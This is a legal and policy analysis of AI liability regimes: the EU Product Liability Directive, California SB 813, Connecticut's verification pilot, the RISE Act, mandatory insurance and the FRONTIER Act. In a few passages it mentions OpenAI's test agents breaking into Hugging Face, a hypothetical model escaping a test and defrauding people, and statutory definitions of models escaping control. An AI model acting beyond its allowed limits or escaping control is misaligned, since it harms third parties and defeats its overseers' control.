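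According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued in *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* that the original proposals matched the positions of large technology companies. That criticism fits the Omnibus's delay of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, better than it fits the changes for general-purpose models, which left the duty to mitigate systemic risk in place.

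### The Product Liability Directive

The AI Act leaves existing rights to compensation in place, so a victim can sue a developer that followed the code. A new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, will make some of these lawsuits easier. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, but the victim must still prove that the product was defective and caused the harm.

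As in American negligence cases, breaking a safety rule hurts a company more than obeying one helps it. A court must presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm the victim suffered, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. Obeying the rules is a full defense only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. For example, if a law forced a developer to block all information about a dangerous chemical, and a user died because its model blocked first-aid advice, the developer could argue that the law caused the defect.

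Following the code would rarely qualify for this defense. The code is voluntary, and even Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks without mandating any particular unsafe design. Compliance would still count as evidence, because courts consider relevant safety requirements when deciding whether a product was defective. The code therefore has the weakest effect in the ranking of legal effects from evidence to preemption. A European court following the directive could not do what the US Supreme Court did in *Riegel* and dismiss a claim merely because a regulator had approved the product.

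A breach of the code would not automatically create the presumption of defect either, since the code isn't mandatory. A victim would have to argue that the developer had also broken Article 55, and that Article 55 counts as a product safety requirement. Courts haven't settled either point. Specific acceptance criteria could give the victim much clearer evidence than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. For example, a developer might promise to release a model only if its filters stopped 99% of dangerous requests, then release it when they stopped only 90%.

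The directive also helps victims get evidence. Once a victim has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Victims could use this to obtain the reports a developer sent to the AI Office, subject to protection for trade secrets. Companies can generally escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may limit this defense. A developer could hardly use this defense if it had described the danger in its own report.

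However, the directive compensates only people, not companies, for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses. It also applies only to products that the developer has put on the market or into service. Hugging Face probably couldn't have claimed under it after the July 2026 break-in, because it is a company and OpenAI was still testing the agents.

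A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have at least partly helped victims like Hugging Face. The Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims that depend on fault, including claims by businesses. In some cases, courts could have presumed that a company's fault had caused its AI system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it expected no agreement. Corporate Europe Observatory called the directive an early casualty of the drive to deregulate. Businesses harmed by AI in Europe must therefore still rely mainly on contracts and on each member state's negligence law, under which they may have to prove both that the developer was at fault and that this fault caused the damage.

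## Liability protection in exchange for certification: California, Connecticut and the RISE Act

The European code of practice gives companies that follow it little protection in court. Some American proposals would offer much more, shielding developers from certain lawsuits if they passed a private body's safety checks. In 2026 California and Connecticut passed laws to approve such bodies, but the laws gave developers far less protection than supporters had first proposed. A federal bill, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, would grant immunity to developers that publish information about their models, without requiring certification.

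### Regulatory markets

The idea behind the state programs comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, who calls it a regulatory market. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum number of serious incidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. They write the detailed rules and check that companies follow them. In the version Hadfield published in 2023 with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, every company must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one and switch later. Supporters expect competition for clients to make private regulators cheaper and more inventive than a government agency.

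Ball adapted the idea in 2025 and made joining voluntary. A developer that didn't want a private regulator could stay under ordinary law, so the government would have to offer a reward for joining. Ball proposes protection from some tort claims. A compulsory regulatory market could work without this protection.

### Why Ball distrusts agencies and courts

Ball expects AI companies to influence a central AI agency, because its officials would depend on their expertise. Ball also worries that a powerful agency would give doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, whose incomes AI threatens, one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down. Lawyers might ask it to require a licensed lawyer to review any legal document an AI model writes. Agencies also adopt new technology slowly, and Congress often underfunds them. For example, the federal bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips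 has support from both parties but still uses outdated computer systems.

Ball's objection to courts is narrower. Ball accepts that developers should pay for many harms, but not for those that customers cause by misusing a model. The paper gives several reasons:

- Telephone companies don't compensate people whom callers defraud, because a telephone has too many possible uses. Intelligence has even more, so almost any harm might count as foreseeable.
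- Plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. If a startup builds a careless product on Anthropic's model, Anthropic is the more attractive target.
- Most cases settle or end in dismissal, so courts set few precedents. The first real safety standards for AI could come from whichever cases happened to reach a jury.
- Only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with about 85% in the federal vaccine injury program.

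The vaccine comparison weakens Ball's case because his proposal, unlike the vaccine program, has no fund to pay victims. Someone harmed through the misuse of a certified model could sue the person who misused it, but that person might be unknown, bankrupt or dead.

The telephone comparison is also imperfect, because a telephone company doesn't listen to calls, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent and can watch for users who keep asking. Ball agrees that developers are often best placed to prevent misuse, and relies on certification to make them do it.

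### What Ball's shield would cover

Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the AI industry. A developer that joined would have to meet one body's published standards and pass an audit every year. In return, victims could not sue it in tort over other people's misuse of its models unless it had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful. The protection would not cover claims under statutes such as consumer protection laws, or claims over the developer's own use of its models.

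The shield would therefore not have covered the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during OpenAI's own tests. Ball's paper says OpenAI should probably be liable in a similar case, in which a model escapes from a test and defrauds people.

Ball also considers two weaker forms of protection. In one, the full shield applies only to smaller harms, such as those under $500 million in property damage. Above that amount, the developer gets either a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care or no protection. This would preserve more of the incentive to prevent large harms than an ordinary liability cap does, but it would treat victims unevenly. Victims of a $400 million disaster would get nothing from the developer, while victims of a $600 million disaster might recover everything. Someone would also have to estimate the damage before the lawsuit could proceed.

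The other version replaces the shield with a rebuttable presumption, but the presumption covers every tort claim, including those that don't involve misuse. Ball expects that some developers would not join under this version.

### How California's bill lost its shield

California's SB 813 initially offered broader liability protection than Ball's proposal. Its sponsor was Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when the paper appeared. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would designate private certifiers, and certification would be a full defense to claims for personal injury or property damage. A company would lose this defense only for intentional misconduct, so even a reckless company could use it. The defense would also protect companies that deployed a certified model and people who used it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis,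 *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

The analysis gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. Companies would also have a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about one might make the harm it caused seem intentional. The committee's staff predicted a ceiling effect, in which developers would do "just enough to achieve and maintain certification".

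The certifiers' independence was another problem. Each applicant would audit its own independence from the AI industry and report the result to the attorney general. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organizations, including itself, had the expertise to become certifiers, so it had an interest in the role its bill would create. Fathom takes no corporate donations, including from AI developers, so developers were not writing their own protection.

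At the committee's April 2025 hearing, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. A plaintiff could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found "contrary to the presumption". The stronger of California's two kinds of rebuttable presumption makes the other side prove the opposite, while the weaker disappears once the other side produces enough contrary evidence. The wording resembles the weaker kind, so an internal email about a skipped safety test might have been enough to overcome it.

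The bill stalled in May 2025, and McNerney revived it in January 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no presumption among the revived bill's provisions. The Assembly passed the final version 67 to 6 in August, and nobody in the Senate voted against it. The governor signed it on September 9, 2026.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set up a process by January 2028 for designating independent verification organizations with expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that an audit took place under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

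Courts could already consider such evidence, as the Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group, pointed out when it opposed the original shield. The new clause may leave developers slightly worse off, because the words "not conclusive" seem to stop a court from ever treating these audits as decisive. The clause also doesn't require the developer to have passed the audit, so a plaintiff could use a critical audit against the developer.

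The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill even when it offered near-total immunity. They objected in part that it gave industry too small a role in the certifying bodies. The enacted law gives companies some of the influence they wanted by requiring the agency to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts.

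### Connecticut's pilot program

Connecticut's program comes closer to government ratification of risk levels. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verification organizations for a pilot that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. Each applicant must list the harms it will check for and propose a definition of "acceptable levels of risk" for each harm. It must also propose measurements and targets.

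For example, an organization applying to be a verifier might define the risk of cyberattacks as acceptable if a model helps with no more than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests in a standard test. The department would have to decide whether to approve the organization, but the act contains no criterion for judging whether that level is low enough. A verifier that wanted clients would have a reason to propose a level that developers could meet.

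The act's effect on lawsuits depends on who is suing:

- In a private lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, the developer can present its verification as evidence, but only for a harm or risk within the scope the state approved.
- If the attorney general or a state agency brings an enforcement action, the developer can't use the verification at all. It creates no presumption, inference or defense.

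The act doesn't grant a presumption in private lawsuits either, so the jury weighs the verification along with the other evidence. Fathom calls this "a meaningful market incentive" for developers to take part. But ordinary rules of evidence might often let a developer tell a jury about a respected certification even without the act. The act may restrict developers more than it helps them, because it keeps the certification out of cases brought by the state.

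A developer loses the benefit if it acted recklessly or willfully, materially misled the verifier, or failed to make a correction the verifier required. This exception is carelessly drafted because it cancels the whole evidence rule, including the rule's limits. Read literally, it would put a developer that lied to its verifier back under ordinary rules of evidence, and the developer could try to use the certification against the attorney general. A court would probably reject that reading because it would defeat the exception's purpose.

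The Connecticut General Assembly had passed an earlier version of the pilot weeks before, in *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026). Under that version, the department would have signed an agreement with each verifier setting minimum standards for the verifier's work. In the final version, verifiers set their own minimum standards. This change gives the state less control, although the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the two versions as "substantially similar".

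The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. By then the department may know how many developers took part and what verification cost them, but it will probably know very little about whether verification prevents rare, serious harms.

### Immunity for disclosure

Senator Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It is unrelated to New York's similarly named RAISE Act. The bill covers errors by AI products that professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use to serve clients. To qualify for immunity, a developer would have to publish a model specification, which describes how the developer intends the model to behave, and a model card, which summarizes the model's training, testing and limitations. The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known failures and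 suitable uses.

The developer would have 30 days to update this material after releasing a new version or discovering an important new way for the model to fail. The immunity wouldn't cover recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud.

The RISE Act relies on professionals to protect their clients. A doctor who knows that a model often misreads a certain kind of scan can check those scans by hand, and already owes patients a duty of care. American courts apply similar reasoning to prescription drugs, where the manufacturer generally has to warn the doctor rather than the patient. But under the bill, nobody would certify that the model was safe enough. A developer that found a flaw could document it and keep its immunity without fixing it, unless leaving it in place was reckless.

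### The same explosion under each law

Suppose an engineer uses an AI model to choose safety valves for a client's chemical plant. The model confuses two units of pressure, the engineer misses the mistake, and an explosion does $100 million of damage to the plant. The developer knew about the fault but had decided against a $1 million fix. A jury could reasonably find that decision careless but not reckless. The developer had also obtained any certification or audit the law provides for.

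| Law | What the developer had to do | Who checks | Result of the client's lawsuit | What removes the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Show "heightened care" and follow best practices | Private certifier designated by the attorney general | The developer wins, and so does the engineer. | Intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, as amended in spring 2025 | The same | The same | The court presumes due care, but the decision to skip the fix would probably overcome this. | Contrary evidence |
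| SB 813, as enacted | Undergo an audit under a recognized standard | Auditor, which may be a state-designated organization | The jury weighs the audit against the skipped fix. | No specific conduct, but the jury can give the audit little weight |
| Connecticut pilot | Meet a verifier's standards | One of up to five state-approved organizations | The jury hears about the verification only if its approved scope covers this kind of error. | Recklessness, misleading the verifier, or ignoring a required correction |
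| RISE Act | Publish the required documents and disclose known failures | Nobody | The developer wins if it disclosed the fault. | Recklessness, fraud, or inadequate disclosure |

Under the RISE Act, the client could still sue the engineer, but an engineer with $5 million of insurance could pay only a small part of the loss.

Now suppose a criminal caused the same explosion by using the model to hack into the plant. The RISE Act wouldn't protect the developer, because no professional was using the model to serve a client. A Connecticut jury would hear about the verification if it covered cyberattacks. Ball's shield would block the client's claim against the developer unless skipping safeguards had been grossly negligent. The shield wouldn't apply to the engineer's case, which involved no misuse. For catastrophic misuse, Ball's plan therefore offers developers much more protection than the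 RISE Act or either enacted law.

Weak protection preserves victims' rights, but it gives developers little reason to volunteer for certification. Suppose a developer would pay $5 million a year for certification and expects to pay $50 million a year in damages without it. If telling juries about the certificate cut those damages by 4%, the developer would save only $2 million. A presumption that cut them by 20% would save $10 million and make certification worthwhile. TechNet complained that the January 2026 version of SB 813 lacked "clear incentives". Both state programs will probably depend on customers, insurers or government buyers asking for certification.

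### Verifiers that developers choose and pay

Weil argues that verifiers have a conflict of interest when developers choose and pay them, and compares them to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid the agencies for ratings and could take their business to whichever agency was most generous. The agencies gave their highest rating to many mortgage bonds that later failed. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its highest rating in 2006.

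California tries to limit this conflict of interest by forbidding verifiers to accept payment that depends on the result of their assessments, but a verifier that fails a client may still lose it to a competitor the next year. Connecticut requires applicants to have policies for avoiding conflicts of interest but doesn't specify who pays the applicants. A liability shield would make the conflict worse, because developers would have more to gain from a lenient verifier.

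Ball's main safeguard is the power to revoke a verifier's license. If a verifier lost its license for overlooking serious problems, all its clients would lose their liability protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. This would give developers a reason to avoid verifiers known for leniency.

The strength of this incentive depends on how likely the government is to revoke a lenient verifier's license. Suppose a lenient verifier saves a developer $20 million a year in safety costs, and losing the shield would cost the developer $500 million. The developer would choose the lenient verifier if it put the chance of revocation below 4% a year. A government might hesitate to revoke the license of a verifier that most of the industry used, since that would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once. Weil adds that the government would need enough expertise to tell when a verifier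 was too lenient, and that with that expertise it would have much less need for private verifiers.

Supporters of private verification also expect competition to improve the verifiers' methods. This is plausible where results are easy to observe. If one verifier's clients had twice as many data breaches as similar companies, customers and officials could notice within a year or two. But they couldn't compare verifiers' records on catastrophes that might never happen, so verifiers might compete on price and leniency instead.

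Supporters' favorite precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private organization whose safety mark appears on billions of products, even though manufacturers pay for its tests. Weil replies that UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money if it approved dangerous electrical equipment. Manufacturers can now pay for the tests without compromising the results because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want a mark they can trust. But many of the people an AI model might harm are not its customers.

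A government could keep private verifiers but reduce the conflict of interest by not letting developers choose them. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

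The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. An AI law could also assign verifiers, though inspectors could recheck only the measurable parts of the verifiers' work.

### Mandatory insurance

Weil would instead require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would have a reason to estimate a developer's risk accurately, because it would have to pay the resulting claims if it underestimated the risk and would lose the customer if it charged too much. It could hire the same experts a verifier would. It could also monitor the developer during the policy and refuse to renew coverage unless the developer fixed safety problems. A new training run or the public release of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, could trigger a new assessment.

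The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay. Developers would get no immunity. A developer that insurers found hard to assess would probably pay a higher premium, which it could lower by letting outsiders examine its models.

Insurers have little data on serious AI accidents, but Weil points out that they covered satellite launches and cyberattacks before they had long records of losses. Some insurers already cover losses from chatbot errors. Weil also cites car insurance, which nearly every American state requires. Insurers fund an institute that rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, because insurers pay when a customer injures one.

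Insurers can misjudge risk even when their own money is at stake. Before 2008, specialized insurers such as Ambac guaranteed many of the mortgage securities that the rating agencies had overrated, and Ambac's parent company filed for bankruptcy in 2010. Weil accepts that insurance needs careful design, including enough capital behind each policy and rules that make developers pay part of any loss.

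Insurance works least well for the largest harms. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 million data breach, and its insurer can pay in full. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so halving the risk would save both the insurer and society $5 million a year. Now suppose the developer also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, but the insurer can pay only $10 billion. Halving that risk would save society $500 million a year in expected harm but save the insurer only $5 million. The premium would therefore give the developer far too little reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

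Weil proposes several ways to fill this gap. Developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act. The government could cover losses beyond what insurers can pay, as it does for terrorism. Government coverage would help compensate victims, but it wouldn't make developers safer unless they also bore some of the cost. Weil would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, while public officials continued to oversee the most extreme risks. The government would still need its own experts for the catastrophes that are hardest to assess.

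## The FRONTIER Act and "acceptable levels" of catastrophic risk mitigation

The verification programs in California and Connecticut are voluntary for developers. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers and write into law a test for how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with five cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

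### What changed from the Great American AI Act

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft's three-year block on state laws about model development, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The July bill is much shorter than the nearly 300-page draft and preempts state law on fewer subjects, but its preemption has no end date.

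The new bill also changed who decides what risk is acceptable. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a supporter's article in the Washington Examiner, the draft would have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, set the level with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. The FRONTIER Act gives CAISI no role. Congress would define the level in one sentence, and private verifiers would apply it.

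### Benefits that outweigh the risk

Under section 2 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), mitigation is acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The Act defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as California's law, with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage. The harm must involve a model that helped make a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaped control.

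Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion of benefits a year and has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, well below the benefits, so the model passes easily. A $100 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, 50 times its cost. A jury might well call a developer careless for skipping the safeguard, but the model would pass without it.

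The acceptable risk also rises with the benefits. This model would pass with any risk below 1 in 20 per year. If a new version brought $100 billion of benefits, it would pass with any risk below 1 in 10. The NRC's safety goals for reactors, by contrast, don't loosen when a plant produces more electricity.

Unlike the FDA, which weighs a drug's benefits and risks for patients, a verifier could weigh a model's benefits to customers against its harm to other people. The bill also doesn't specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those beyond what models already on the market provide, which could be far smaller.

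The result may depend on how the verifier values lives. A model with $5 billion of annual benefits and a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing a million people would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year. At $13 million per life, close to the figures that US agencies use, the expected harm is $13 billion and the model fails, but at $4 million per life the harm is $4 billion and it passes. The NRC publishes the value it puts on a unit of radiation exposure, but the bill contains no such figure.

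The test could also be extremely strict. At $13 million per life, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth is about $10 trillion of expected harm, more than almost any model could offer in benefits. A verifier that took human extinction seriously might therefore fail every frontier model, while one that considered only ordinary cyberattacks might pass them all.

### Who applies the test

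The bill divides developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below. The size limits apply to the previous three years.

| Developer | Size | Main added duties | Outside judgment of whether the risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents | None |
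| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year | None. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework. |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Hire a licensed IVO | The IVO judges this at least every six months. |

Large and very large developers set their own thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and they decide whether to release the model. The section on frameworks doesn't use the phrase "acceptable levels", so a developer that is large but not very large never has to show anyone that its models meet that standard.

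A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. An applicant would submit its benchmarks, measurements and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assessed reached acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. This is close to ratification of a method, except that the government approves the verifier's method rather than the developer's.

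The Under Secretary would also write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. These must cover the developer's risk thresholds, among other subjects, so an ambitious official might try to specify how strict the thresholds should be. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the rulemaking power "narrow", and a developer would probably challenge such a rule. It could also challenge a fine for breaking the rule, because the section that creates the duty and the fines doesn't mention the minimum requirements, although the summary says frameworks must conform to them.

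A very large developer chooses its own IVO, so Weil's objection to verifiers that depend on their clients applies. The bill forbids a developer from making the annual auditor's pay depend on the audit's result. It has no such ban for IVOs, though it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on their conflicts of interest.

The licensing rules would push in the other direction. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO therefore protects its license by reporting weaknesses. The threat of revocation depends on the government discovering that a model failed, which may not happen until there is a catastrophe.

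### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary must take advances in training efficiency into account when reviewing the limits for computing power, revenue and spending, but may only raise the limits or leave them unchanged. King, who supports the bill, considers the inability to lower them a weakness because developers may learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^26 next year and about 3 × 10^25 the year after, well below the limit.

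King also objects that a company must exceed both the revenue and the spending limits to reach the top tier. A research company that had spent $12 billion but sold nothing wouldn't even reach the "large" tier, which also requires revenue. It wouldn't need a framework, auditor or IVO, and it wouldn't have to publish a report on a model until it released that model to others. It would still have to report serious incidents to the government.

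### What happens after an adverse report

Suppose an IVO concludes that a very large developer's filters against cyberattacks are too weak, and the developer receives the report on March 1.

1. The IVO sends the same report to the Under Secretary, with the corrections it recommends.
2. By March 15, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or plans to do.
3. Within seven days of getting that answer, so by March 22 at the latest, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
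4. By March 31, the developer sends the Under Secretary its own report, which includes the IVO's concerns and opinion. It also publishes a summary of the original assessment and a redacted copy.

The developer can keep selling the model throughout. It must publish the original assessment but not the IVO's later opinion, so the public might learn that the filters were weak without learning whether the IVO accepted the fix. The bill also exempts the reports from public records requests.

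If the IVO rejects the developer's plan, the bill requires no further step, though the Under Secretary may order another assessment to check whether the developer has made the corrections. A developer faces fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, missing a deadline, failing to publish the assessment, or misleading the government in its own report. But the bill sets no penalty for missing the acceptable level itself or for failing to make a recommended correction. Bullock complained that the June draft left the consequences of an adverse finding unclear, and the FRONTIER Act mostly leaves that problem unresolved.

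One provision might let the Commerce Department fill this gap. It requires the department to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". A broad reading would let the department order developers to make corrections. However, the provision appears among the rules for licensing IVOs, so it may refer only to corrections by IVOs. The list of finable offenses also doesn't include breaking the department's rules.

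A developer might still comply to avoid bad publicity or a lawsuit. If it wrote the correction into its safety framework, it would also have to carry it out, because the bill fines developers that break their own frameworks. But the fines give a reluctant developer a reason to leave the correction out.

### When the government could stop a model

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. If a model failed the test and an IVO found that it presented such a risk, the IVO would have to tell the Secretary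 within 72 hours.

The bill's definition of imminent is unclear. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of a catastrophe. On a literal reading, a model that poses such a risk today poses a "present" one, even if nobody expects an attack soon. The Secretary could then act against any model that failed the test. But the IVO is required to refer a failure only if it poses an imminent risk, which implies that some failures don't.

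Suppose an IVO estimates that a model has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and expects only $10 billion of benefits. The expected harm is $20 billion, so the model fails. But if nothing suggests that an attack is near, a court that took the narrower view could strike down an order against the model, which could then stay on sale.

Emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would get a hearing and, after a final order, review by a federal court in Washington. These rules would protect developers from improvised or politically motivated orders. They would also stop officials from using emergency powers in other laws in the most urgent cases, unless those laws expressly referred to section 8.

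The limit doesn't apply to state officials. A state attorney general could still ask a judge to restrict a model under general state law, as California has done in suing OpenAI.

### Immunity for the verifiers

Section 5(q) of the FRONTIER Act would bar lawsuits against a licensed IVO over losses from a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except in cases of willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. Supporters of certification first sought this kind of liability shield for developers. The June draft also shielded IVOs, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

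The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other products used in public health emergencies. The plaintiff would have to show all of the following:

- The IVO acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose.
- It knew it had no legal or factual justification.
- It disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit.

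The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. The plaintiff also couldn't demand internal documents until the court had decided whether to dismiss the case. An IVO that followed its legal obligations and the government's guidance couldn't be guilty of willful misconduct.

The immunity covers only catastrophes, so an IVO has less to fear from lawsuits over the harms it exists to prevent than from lawsuits over smaller ones. If an IVO took a bribe to approve a dangerous model and the model destroyed $2 billion of a company's property, the IVO would owe the company nothing. It would have no such protection if the same model did $500 million of damage and injured few people, though a plaintiff might still struggle to show that the IVO owed a duty to strangers.

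The practical case for immunity is that an IVO with $50 million in assets couldn't pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe, and that qualified organizations might refuse the work without protection. But developers choose their IVOs, and immunity removes a check on those IVOs because victims couldn't use a lawsuit to find out how a careless approval happened. The bill forbids IVOs to lie in their reports but includes no fine for doing so. An IVO that lied could lose its license, and prosecutors might be able to use the general federal law against false statements.

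### Whether victims could still sue a developer

The bill gives developers no express shield. Section 9 does bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Suppose criminals use a model to disable a hospital network, and the hospitals sue the developer for negligence because its filters were weak. A court would probably let the case proceed, for these reasons:

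1. Since *Riegel*, a duty under tort law can count as a state "requirement", so the developer could argue that section 9 applies to lawsuits.
2. The quality of a filter isn't a matter of disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. A claim that the developer should have warned hospitals or hired outside testers would come closer to the three areas.
3. Section 9 preserves "generally applicable" laws and requirements that don't target AI developers. Negligence law applies to everyone, so even the claims about warnings and testers should survive.

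The developer could still argue that the lawsuit conflicts with the bill's purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a missing airbag because regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices. The statute expressly preserved common-law liability, but the Court held that this didn't rule out a conflict. The developer might argue that Congress had likewise let developers choose their safeguards and IVOs judge whether those safeguards were adequate.

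That argument seems weak here because, under the bill, a developer can make its filters stronger than its IVO requires without asking permission. As in *Wyeth*, a company that can add protection on its own will struggle to argue that federal law kept it from being careful.

### What a favorable report would be worth in court

Unlike the California and Connecticut laws, the bill has no clause on how courts should treat a verifier's report. The usual common-law rule would therefore apply, and a jury could consider a favorable report as evidence of care, but could also reject it.

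The developer would then cite the exception for recent, specific standards from an expert body. An IVO's report might be only a few months old and would cover the developer's own safeguards. But the developer would have hired the IVO, and the public would have had no say in the assessment. The IVO would also have assessed whether the model's total benefits outweighed its risk, while a jury decides whether the developer skipped a worthwhile precaution. So a favorable report would probably help the developer a good deal without deciding the case.

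An adverse report could help victims even more. If the attack on the hospitals came in April, the March 1 report would show that the developer knew its filters were weak, and the developer's written answer of March 15 would show what it chose to do about them. The exemption from public records requests wouldn't stop a court from ordering the developer to hand over these documents.

Victims would find it harder to use negligence per se, which treats a breach of a safety statute as carelessness. The bill does not require developers to reach the acceptable level, so a developer that missed it would not breach a statutory duty. A developer that broke its own framework would breach one, because the bill requires developers to follow their frameworks.

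Developers might also worry about how a jury would react to a document that weighed a million deaths against expected revenue. In Viscusi's experiments, mock jurors punished companies for making such comparisons. If the FRONTIER Act became law, developers would have a stronger reason to ask Congress for a liability shield later.

### The arguments for and against the bill

Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, argues that the bill sets one public standard and holds both developers and verifiers to it, while letting verifiers compete to improve their methods. King similarly argues that technical standards written into a statute would soon be out of date, and that licensed bodies could recruit former AI company engineers and other specialists. King also thinks it sensible to reserve the costly review of a framework's merits for the largest companies. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that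 would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI also supports the bill.

According to King, Bullock called the June draft "net-negative as written" but later called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, welcomed the changes but objected to leaving the release decision with developers. ARI's president, Brad Carson, argued in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that companies with a strong incentive to release risky models would decide whether the benefits justified the risk. His argument understates the IVO's role, since the IVO must apply the same test. But an IVO can't veto a release, and smaller developers wouldn't have an IVO.

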